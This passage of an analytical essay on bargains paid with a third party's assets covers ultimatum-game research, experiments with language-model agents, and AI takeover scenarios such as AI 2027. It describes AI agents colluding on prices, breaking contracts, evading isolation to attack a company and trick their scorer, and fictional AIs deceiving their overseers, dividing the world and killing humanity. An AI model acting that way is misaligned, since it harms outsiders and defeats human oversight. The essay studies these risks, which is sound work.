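*Responder Feelings in a Three-Player Three-Option Ultimatum Game* describes a game in which responders could accept an offer, refuse it in a way that penalised the proposer, or refuse it in a way that penalised the third player. In the first study, which collected 762 decisions, responders accepted 37% of offers when the third player's share was 1, 51% when it was 20, and 50% when it was 40. Most of the extra refusals at the lowest share penalised the proposer.

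That looks like some concern for the third player, but responders may instead have been punishing the proposer's greed. If the total is fixed, a smaller share for the third player means a larger one for the proposer. Responders' own share mattered far more. They accepted 16% of offers that gave them 1 and 76% of those that gave them 20.

Later research on these games has mostly agreed with Güth and van Damme about what the third player gets. *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* summarises the literature, describing the amounts as comparatively small and saying that a passive third player does not fundamentally change the bargaining between the other two. In *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008) tested several groups of subjects on a version where only the proposer knew the amount to be divided. They attributed the behaviour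 mainly to strategic play and concern for others.

In all these games one person proposes and another answers. Schwaninger (2021) instead let two people bargain freely over how much they and a powerless third person would each get, which is closer to the position of R and A. The bargainers cared more about being fair to each other than to the third person. Each would give the third person something only if the other gave the same amount.

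If each bargainer gives only as much as the other, the less generous one sets the amount. When one is willing to give 10 and the other only 2, the third person can expect about 4 in total instead of 12. Maria Theresa, who disliked the partition of Poland but would not be the only one to stay out of it, was in a similar position.

Secrecy also seems to hurt whoever has less information. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports that in two-sided bargaining, proposers became less generous and responders accepted more unfair offers as the researchers removed information. A secret agreement to pay with a third party's assets keeps information from that party and from anyone who might have objected on its behalf.

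These results fit the view that people short-change a third party because it is easy. The proposers at Tilburg had plenty of points to share and still left the third player near the minimum. But the third player starts with nothing, so the worst a proposer can do is fail to share a windfall. Paying for a deal with an outsider's assets takes something the outsider already has. I expect people to be more reluctant to do that, but the games don't measure how much more.

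### Language models with and without the means to pay

Researchers now run many of the same games with language-model agents, which are programs built on systems such as GPT and Claude that act on instructions. Human results are a poor guide to what these agents will do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with published human averages. People offer about 40% of the money in ultimatum games, and only one model matched that. None matched how much people give away when the recipient cannot refuse, which is the situation closest to the third player's.

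Research on contracts between artificial agents predates these models. Starting in 2022, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and colleagues let agents trained by trial and error agree on payments that depended on what each did. Those agents could only adjust a number in a fixed contract, whereas language models can write the terms themselves.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so a player always gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does.

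A side payment can change this. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player now scores one point more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

In the experiment, each model proposed a contract of this kind, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if the players accepted it. Acceptance matters because Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that payments a player can promise alone will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

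Each match-up was run three times. The table shows each model's average result, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 100 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Model | Without contracts | With payment contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13 | 114 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 9 | 106 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 56 |
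| GPT-4o | −13 | 45 |
| Average | 7 | 80 |

Every model did better with contracts, including GPT-4o, the oldest and least capable. But the gap between the best and worst results grew from 27 points to 69, and the two Gemini versions earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, partly at other models' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second to last even though it was not a weak model, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to its sometimes being overly nice. Its score also has a wide margin of error, 29 points either way. This is decent evidence that payments let some models take more than others, but the models that lost out were not always the less capable ones.

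Payments helped most, but agents could still cooperate much of the time without them. The average was 70 when agents could hand their decision to a neutral mediator and 59 when the same two agents met repeatedly.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied a case where one player has a stronger position. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a 4 × 4 board of coloured squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing.

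On 40 of the 80 boards, Red can finish without help and Blue cannot. Suppose Blue needs one red chip and both have a direct route of six moves. Without a deal, Red finishes with 10 chips and scores 70, while Blue scores 0. If Red uses one of its red chips for one of Blue's moves, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75. Blue can then give Red 10 points, leaving Red with 75 and Blue with 65, so a small side payment is enough to make both better off than they would be without a deal.

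Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself. Without contracts, the two players never both did better on any of these boards than they could have done alone. They could promise to pay for each other's moves, but they broke these promises 32% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Contracts enforced by a computer program raised the players' combined score across all boards from 77% to 89% of the maximum. A player who had promised a chip and couldn't deliver it scored zero. On the unequal boards, the contracts mainly helped the weaker side, Blue, whose score rose by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to identify how Red could use its advantage and settled for balanced agreements.

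The terms became more lopsided when players could transfer points directly, the closest thing in this game to money. Only one player stood to receive anything in 39% of such contracts on the unequal boards, and in 74% for the two Qwen models. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it finished an average of 7.4 points ahead. The theory of side payments predicts this advantage for the side with the better outside option. Because each model played itself, these figures don't show whether a more capable model exploits a weaker one.

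On boards where neither player could finish alone, contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract. Both players finished 46% of the time with ordinary-language contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with program-enforced contracts. The models often turned down further trades they needed, on the grounds that the contract already covered them.

The results of both experiments depended heavily on enforcement. The agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) could choose whether to honor their contracts, and they broke them when it suited them. They also negotiated poorly, doing worse than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions. Forbidding breaches in the instructions, or letting the agents expect to deal with each other again, made them more reliable but often substantially reduced the value they obtained. Agents that could pay but not trust each other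 would face the problem Kapstein described for states.

### Deals that make someone else worse off

In the contract experiments, everyone affected by a deal could take part in making it. This design works well for testing Coase's argument but poorly for studying outside payments, because T, the weaker party, has no vote on those. In their impact statement, Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents who disregard others can amount to collusion and reduce total welfare.

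Price-fixing is a kind of collusion that outsiders pay for. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents set prices as competing sellers. Agents told to value future profits ended up charging buyers, who had no part in the game, more than the competitive price. Prices were 36% above the competitive price with three such sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The increase was 10% when a patient agent faced a short-sighted one and 21% when a larger model faced a smaller one. The collusion collapsed when language models competed with an older type of learning algorithm.

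These sellers took money from outsiders without being short of it. This only partly resembles an outside payment, because the sellers had no separate dispute to settle, each collected from its own customers, and none gave anything to a rival. Still, the rapid fall between three sellers and five suggests that such arrangements get harder to sustain as more parties have to go along with them.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five agents negotiate a package of five issues with four options each. Four votes are enough to pass a package, so four agents could in principle agree on something that harms the fifth. The researchers gave one agent a hidden preference for no agreement, and were mainly interested in whether the others could work out whom to trust. The others identified the saboteur within a few games, but leaving out a saboteur is very different from taking something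 from a bystander.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) has the most relevant design. Agents playing a competitive game are offered a secret tool that would help them and a partner at the other players' expense. The offer states that the advantage is unfair, so an agent that accepts cannot have overlooked the harm. The researchers tested twelve models with six wordings of the offer. However, the victims are competitors who are also trying to win.

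None of these experiments lets two agents settle a dispute by handing over something that a third agent already owns. The worked example could be turned into one that does. Agents would play R, A and T with the payoffs given there, and R would have no money in half of the games and enough to pay A 12 in the other half. If R offered T's land only when it had no money, that would suggest it acted out of need, whereas offering the land in both halves would suggest it preferred giving up T's land to spending its own money.

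The instructions could determine the result, though. Even when R has money, it does better by offering T's land, so an agent told to score as many points as it can should do that every time. Most of the experiments with language models give such instructions. *CoopEval*, for example, tells each model to maximise its own points. A useful test would also need agents whose client had said nothing about third parties, since that would show the agents' own dispositions.

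It would also need newer models. Developers have since released more capable models than GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and a model that could see how to use Red's advantage on those boards might not settle for a balanced agreement. The agents in these games also stood to lose only points. A version with real budgets would be expensive to run, and it would raise the question of whether whoever played T had consented.

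## Whether AI systems with money and computing power would need a third party's assets

Russia and Austria had little to offer each other in 1771 except land. Two rival AI systems, or two companies that leave their bargaining to such systems, could offer other things, such as money and computing power.

| Means of payment | Why a rival might accept it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It buys most of what a system could need | Someone has to hold the account |
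| Computing power | The recipient can run more copies of itself and do more research | It makes the recipient stronger |
| Energy | Chips need it to run | It is hard to move far from the power station |
| Access to data, software or networks | The recipient may not be able to buy it elsewhere | The provider can withdraw it |
| Shares of future resources, such as minerals in space | They can be any size and cost nothing today | They are worthless unless someone enforces the promise |

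An AI system doesn't legally own the money or computing power it uses. No major legal system lets a program hold property in its own name, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. But a program can spend money that belongs to a customer or company, which decides how much it may spend. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviews it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected most people to be reluctant at first to let AI agents buy things without oversight, and small automatic purchases to become normal over the following years.

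An agent that bargains for a company pays with the company's money, so the company is in R's position. A system that pursues its own aims, however, has a legal budget limit of zero. It may control a cryptocurrency wallet or a data centre, but someone else owns them, so it makes an outside payment if it trades them away without permission.

### R can pay, but T's land is still cheaper

Suppose that R, in the worked example, has money again and can pay A 12 for the province. R no longer needs T's land to avoid a war. But R ends with 100 if A takes the land and 88 if R pays cash, while A ends with 13 if it takes the land and 12 if it accepts cash. Both therefore still prefer that A take T's land.

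R prefers to pay with the weaker party's land because the land costs R nothing. Making the land more costly to seize doesn't necessarily remove this preference, because R can add cash to the offer. The land is worth 15 to A, so if seizing it costs more than 5, A nets less than its war value of 10 and refuses the land as the whole payment. If seizing it costs 8, for example, A nets 7, and R can add 4 to bring A to 11. R then keeps 96, compared with 89 if it paid the whole 11 itself.

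| Cost to A of seizing the land | If R has no money | If R has enough money |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A takes T's land | A takes T's land |
| 8 | R and A fight, and T keeps its land | A takes T's land and some cash |
| 16 | R and A fight, and T keeps its land | R pays A in cash, and T keeps its land |

T is therefore safe from a poor R once the land costs more than 5 to seize, but from a rich R only once it costs more than 15. Money makes T harder to protect by force in this example because R can use it to make up for less attractive land. A poor R goes to war instead, which hurts R and A but not T, as long as the fighting stays away from T's land.

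Money does make it easier for T to pay R to give up the settlement. When R's only alternative was war, T would have had to pay it more than 70. Now R's alternative is to pay A 12, so T can offer R 14 on condition that R pays A. R ends with 102, A with 12 and T with 26. A could offer R at most 1 to refuse, since A gains only 1 by taking the land instead of the cash. The three together have 140, the most they can get. But R has received 14 for not giving away land it doesn't own, so it has a reason to threaten T's land even if it never meant to trade it.

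A law could remove the preference if R expected to lose more than 12 by breaking it. If R had a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed 48. Secret agreements lower that chance. A system that owns nothing is also hard to fine, so the penalty would have to fall on its developer or the company using it, and would work only if whoever paid it controlled the system.

R may also care what happens to T. T loses 40 in the outside payment, so R prefers to pay cash if it gives T's losses more than 0.3 times the weight of its own (0.3 × 40 = 12). If the land were worth 800 to T, any weight above 0.015 would be enough. Even slight concern for T can therefore rule out the most harmful bargains. An agent instructed only to maximise its own points, like most of those in the language-model experiments, gives T's losses no weight.

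### When rich rivals would need T's land again

R may not have enough money. If it can pay only 6, it falls 4 short of A's war value. A third of T's land would cover the difference, because A would net about 4.3 from it, assuming that the land's value and the cost of seizing it fall in proportion. R would still rather give A all the land and keep the 6. AI systems might be fighting over control of all later AI development, which could be worth more than everything either of them has. The budget limit would then matter only if they couldn't divide that control, since rivals who can share it don't need to pay each other.

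Computing power is also awkward as a payment when the rivals are fighting over it. Suppose each unit that R gives A raises A's war value by half a unit, because A can use it to fight. Receiving 12 units would raise A's war value from 10 to 16, so A would no longer be satisfied with 12. R would have to give more than 20 units for A to do better by accepting the deal than by fighting. If each unit raises A's war value by a whole unit or more, no amount is enough. R would then need to offer something A wants but can't fight with, which T might own.

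Alternatively, a rival might try to win by taking computing power from someone weaker. In *AI 2027* the American government plans to take data centres from companies that have fallen behind and give them to the leading company, OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In one of the story's endings, the other companies' leaders co-operate and accept token payments for the computing power. They also get places in OpenBrain's new governance structure, which is some compensation, at least for the leaders.

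R could pay A in something like instalments by letting it use R's data centres and cutting it off if it attacks, but A would have to trust R not to cut it off anyway. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a follow-up scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States makes a similar offer. It sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for countries that agree to inspections and don't host a dangerous escaped AI. More than a dozen countries refuse, partly because accepting would make them dependent on the United States. T's land avoids this problem because A can hold it without relying on R.

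Finally, the rivals may have no good that both of them value. This seems less likely for AI systems than for eighteenth-century rulers, because money, energy and computing power help with almost any aim. But a system that expects its rival to replace it can't spend money once it has been replaced. It may accept only a promise that its successor will pursue its aims, which neither money nor land can guarantee.

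### Bargains between AI systems that leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book that if people built superhuman AI, they would by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yudkowsky also argued in 2022 that 20 superintelligent systems with different aims would co-operate with each other but not with humanity, because people couldn't reason reliably about the systems' code and so couldn't take part in their agreements.

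According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), Yudkowsky expects agreements between AI systems to give each system at least as much as it could get through conflict. Ideally the systems would read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared set of goals that reflected the deal. Code that a rival can read would reveal a system's intentions and could bind it to its promises, which would remove both of Fearon's main causes of war. Bayesian Investor doubts that this would work so neatly, because an explicit formula may not fully describe what a system values, and one system may be unsure whether another has shown it the real code.

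If Yudkowsky is right, the danger to people follows from the bargaining range. Each party gets at least its war value, so a party that would gain nothing by fighting, like T in the worked example, is guaranteed nothing. People would be safer if the systems still needed them for something, as Britain needed Portugal's port, or if one of the systems cared about them.

*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* discusses a proposal to protect people by setting AI systems against each other. On this view, systems whose aims conflict with ours will also have aims that conflict with each other's, so people could give each a reason to betray the others. The post argues that the systems would ally instead. A commenter in *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* objected that partly aligned systems would tend to form their own coalition around humanity's interests, the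 natural point of agreement, and that the others might then form a rival one.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had discovered a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack is evidence that agents can co-operate against an outsider, but not that rivals will pay each other, because many of these agents shared the aim of tricking the program that scored their test.

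### What the AIs in "AI 2027" pay each other with

*AI 2027* has two endings, and each contains a secret deal between an American AI and a Chinese one.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain rebuilds its AI to make it safer, and the new system, Safer-4, serves its American overseers. In July 2028, DeepCent-2, a Chinese system that only pretends to serve China, secretly contacts Safer-4, and they agree to divide the rights to resources in space. Safer-4 gets most of them because its side is more powerful. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that the exact split comes from something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than ordinary haggling.

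DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and lets Safer-4 do almost anything there. If Safer-4 wants to replace the Chinese government, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for "an extra few percent of resources". In 2030 the AIs help bring down that government in a bloodless coup.

In the race ending, OpenBrain doesn't slow down. The American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, neither of which serves the people who built it, agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposedly built to help everyone flourish but actually has a mixture of the two AIs' aims. Each AI gives up the chance to control the future alone in return for a share in its successor's goals.

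In the 2026 follow-up, Deep-2 and Agent-4 hold biological and conventional weapons and threaten to use them against people. Elara-3, an American AI that serves the United States, settles with them. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The deal also leaves Elara-3 free to act as it chooses on Earth. It later helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, which find out too late that the other two AIs had betrayed them in the deal.

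| Deal | What the AIs pay with | Whose it was | Outside payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown ending, main deal | Rights to resources in space | Nobody's | No, although nobody asked other possible claimants |
| Slowdown ending, extra deal | Power over China, sold for more of space | The Chinese government's | Yes |
| Race ending | Shares in the goals of a successor that will run the world's AI chips | The chips belonged to companies and governments | Yes, in effect |
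| 2026 follow-up | Shares of space, and a free hand on Earth | Space was nobody's, but Earth was not theirs to give | Partly |

In the slowdown ending, the AIs can already reach a deal by dividing space, so DeepCent-2 doesn't need to sell China to avoid a war. It sells China because China is worth almost nothing to it and something to Safer-4. R has the same preference once it can pay in cash.

In the race ending, the AIs' deal creates Consensus-1 but doesn't hand over any particular human land. Consensus-1 takes over human areas later, after its factories and robots have filled the zones that governments had set aside for them. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. By then it has no rival to pay, so this isn't a side payment either. But the deal had removed the last rival that might have stopped it.

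The bargain in the follow-up is more extreme than the balance of power would suggest. Shortly before the deal, Deep-2 and Agent-4 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, yet they receive 75% of space. In Fearon's formula, the most the other side should concede is p + cB, where p is their chance of winning and cB is the other side's cost of war. With p at 0.1 and a concession of 0.75, Elara-3's cost of war must be at least 0.65 of everything at stake. The story gives two reasons for such a high cost. Elara-3 strongly dislikes the deaths a war would cause, which makes it easier to threaten, and it would rather have a small certain share than risk losing everything.

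In all three deals, the AIs solve the problem of trust by designing Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, along with chips that can run nothing else, and then gradually replacing their old chips. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own computing infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Once enough of the new chips are in place, neither AI depends on the other's goodwill. In a discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a reader pointed out that owning part of space means being able to decide how to use it and to stop others from taking it. Consensus-1 would have to provide that protection.

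This would answer Kapstein's worry about payments that no court can enforce, but it may not be feasible. *AI 2027 Response* argues that a system's values are bound up with its whole architecture, so it may be impractical to extract them and build them into a successor in time. The two AIs might then prefer to fight, or might agree to a kind of Russian roulette in which chance decides which of them survives. Like the coin toss for the province in the worked example, this gives the loser a strong reason to break the agreement. The gamble would not require anyone else's assets, though the winner could still take them afterwards.

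None of this is evidence of how real AI systems would bargain. *AI 2027* says its authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they aimed for a good outcome in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo himself thought the events of the follow-up "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". The scenarios are more useful as worked examples, because they show who gives what to whom and why the parties accept it.

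### Would abundance make it cheap to leave everyone better off?

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that if AI makes resources grow enormously, almost everyone can become much better off by co-operating, and fighting for a larger share becomes a poor gamble.

Suppose two rivals hold 100 each, a third party T holds 40, and each doubling of its resources is worth the same to a rival. If the rivals split T's 40 equally, each goes from 100 to 120, about a quarter of a doubling. If their own resources first grow a thousandfold while T's stay at 40, each goes from 100,000 to 100,020, about three ten-thousandths of a doubling. A 1% chance that the theft starts a fight in which a rival loses half its resources would then be an expected loss more than thirty times as large as the gain.

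This means the rivals would give up little by leaving T the 40 it has now, but much more by leaving T its current one-sixth share of all resources. If T's holdings also grow a thousandfold, to 40,000, each rival can still raise its total by 20% by taking half of them. Drexler's argument therefore supports the claim that people would keep their present standard of living more strongly than the claim that they would keep their share of the future. In the 2026 scenario, people keep Earth and become far richer, but lose three quarters of space.

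The argument also depends on what the rivals want. A system that values every additional unit equally gains as much from T's 40 when it has 100,000 as when it has 100. In the race ending, Consensus-1 kills people even though it has an entire solar system to use. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that it could have mined Mercury and the asteroids if Earth had been special to it. It partly inherited its aims from Agent-4, which had no concern for human preferences, much as most people don't think about what insects prefer.

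Safer-4 and Elara-3 save Earth in the other two stories because they care about it and their rivals mostly don't. This gives some support to the commenter who expected partly aligned systems to gather around humanity's interests, although in a story the writers decide whether such a system exists. Abundance lets the rivals protect the third party with a small share of their resources, but at least one of them still has to want to do so.

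### Property rights for AI systems

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They think that without these rights, people and advanced AI systems would be in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to attack first. If the systems could own property and trade, both sides would gain more from years of exchange than from a single attack.

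Their proposal concerns relations between AI systems and people, but it would also affect bargains between AI systems. A system that can own money has a budget limit above zero, so it can pay a rival without giving away what belongs to its developer or host government. DeepCent-2 legally owned nothing, and it may have sold China partly because it had little else to sell. Or it may have sold China because it lost little by giving it up, in which case owning money would have made no difference. The worked example favours the second explanation, since R sells T's land even when R has cash.

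An AI system that owned property would have an interest in courts that protect property, but it might want that protection only for itself and other powerful owners. In 1911 European governments recognised France's title to the Congo without recognising any claim by the people who lived there. AI systems could similarly respect one another's property while ignoring people's.

The promise of future trade also protects people only while they have something to sell. In the race ending, a few people still trade with the robot economy, for example by collecting old equipment to sell as scrap. If trade with people is worth 5 to the systems and people's land is worth 13, the systems gain by taking the land and giving up the trade. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest while AI systems still depend on human labour, factories and energy. Rights granted during that period might last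 longer if people used the time to build courts and other safeguards that powerful systems couldn't easily evade.

### Cheaper bargaining

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could make bargaining so cheap that people could negotiate over harms they now simply suffer. An agent could notice that a deal affected its client, put a price on the harm, and negotiate with thousands of others. Peyman Shahidi, John Horton and colleagues discuss similar savings in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), but they also expect new problems, such as markets congested by agents' messages and offers.

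An agent of this kind could help T by discovering R and A's plan early and offering R the 14 needed to save T's land. But T would still need the money to pay for what it already owned. Krier's kind of bargaining therefore works best where the law first gives T a secure right to its land, so that R or A has to pay T. A would then offer at most 15 for land that T values at 40, and T would refuse.

Easy bargaining also helps the rivals. In *AI 2027*, the two AIs reach their deal quickly and hide it behind a public treaty. If R and A have agents that can negotiate in seconds while T has to call a parliament, T may learn about the bargain even later than Portugal did. The outcome therefore depends on who has the agents and whether rivals must disclose a deal before it takes effect.

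### Why capable AI systems might still fight

All these proposals assume that rivals who can pay each other will eventually settle. Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni examine that assumption in *When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?* (2022). They argue that capable AI systems would generally have better ways than governments to share information and make binding commitments, but might sometimes lack them or choose not to use them. A system may be unable to reveal one fact without exposing a weakness, or may bind itself to a demand before learning what its rival has done. It may also want to harm its rival as an end in itself.

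A badly timed commitment can cause a war that more money would not prevent. Suppose any payment from R to A between 10 and 70 would leave both better off than war, but R has bound itself never to pay more than 12 and A has bound itself never to accept less than 20. Neither can change its position, so they fight. More money would not help R, because its commitment, rather than a lack of money, stops it from paying 20.

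T's land could close the gap. R could pay 7 and let A take the land, which is worth 13 to A after the cost of seizing it. A would get the 20 it demands, and R would stay under its limit of 12. Even two rich AI systems might need a third party's assets to avoid a war, unless their commitments allowed each to relax its demand once it learned of the other's. Clifton and his co-authors want developers to think about such problems before systems can make commitments that nobody can undo.
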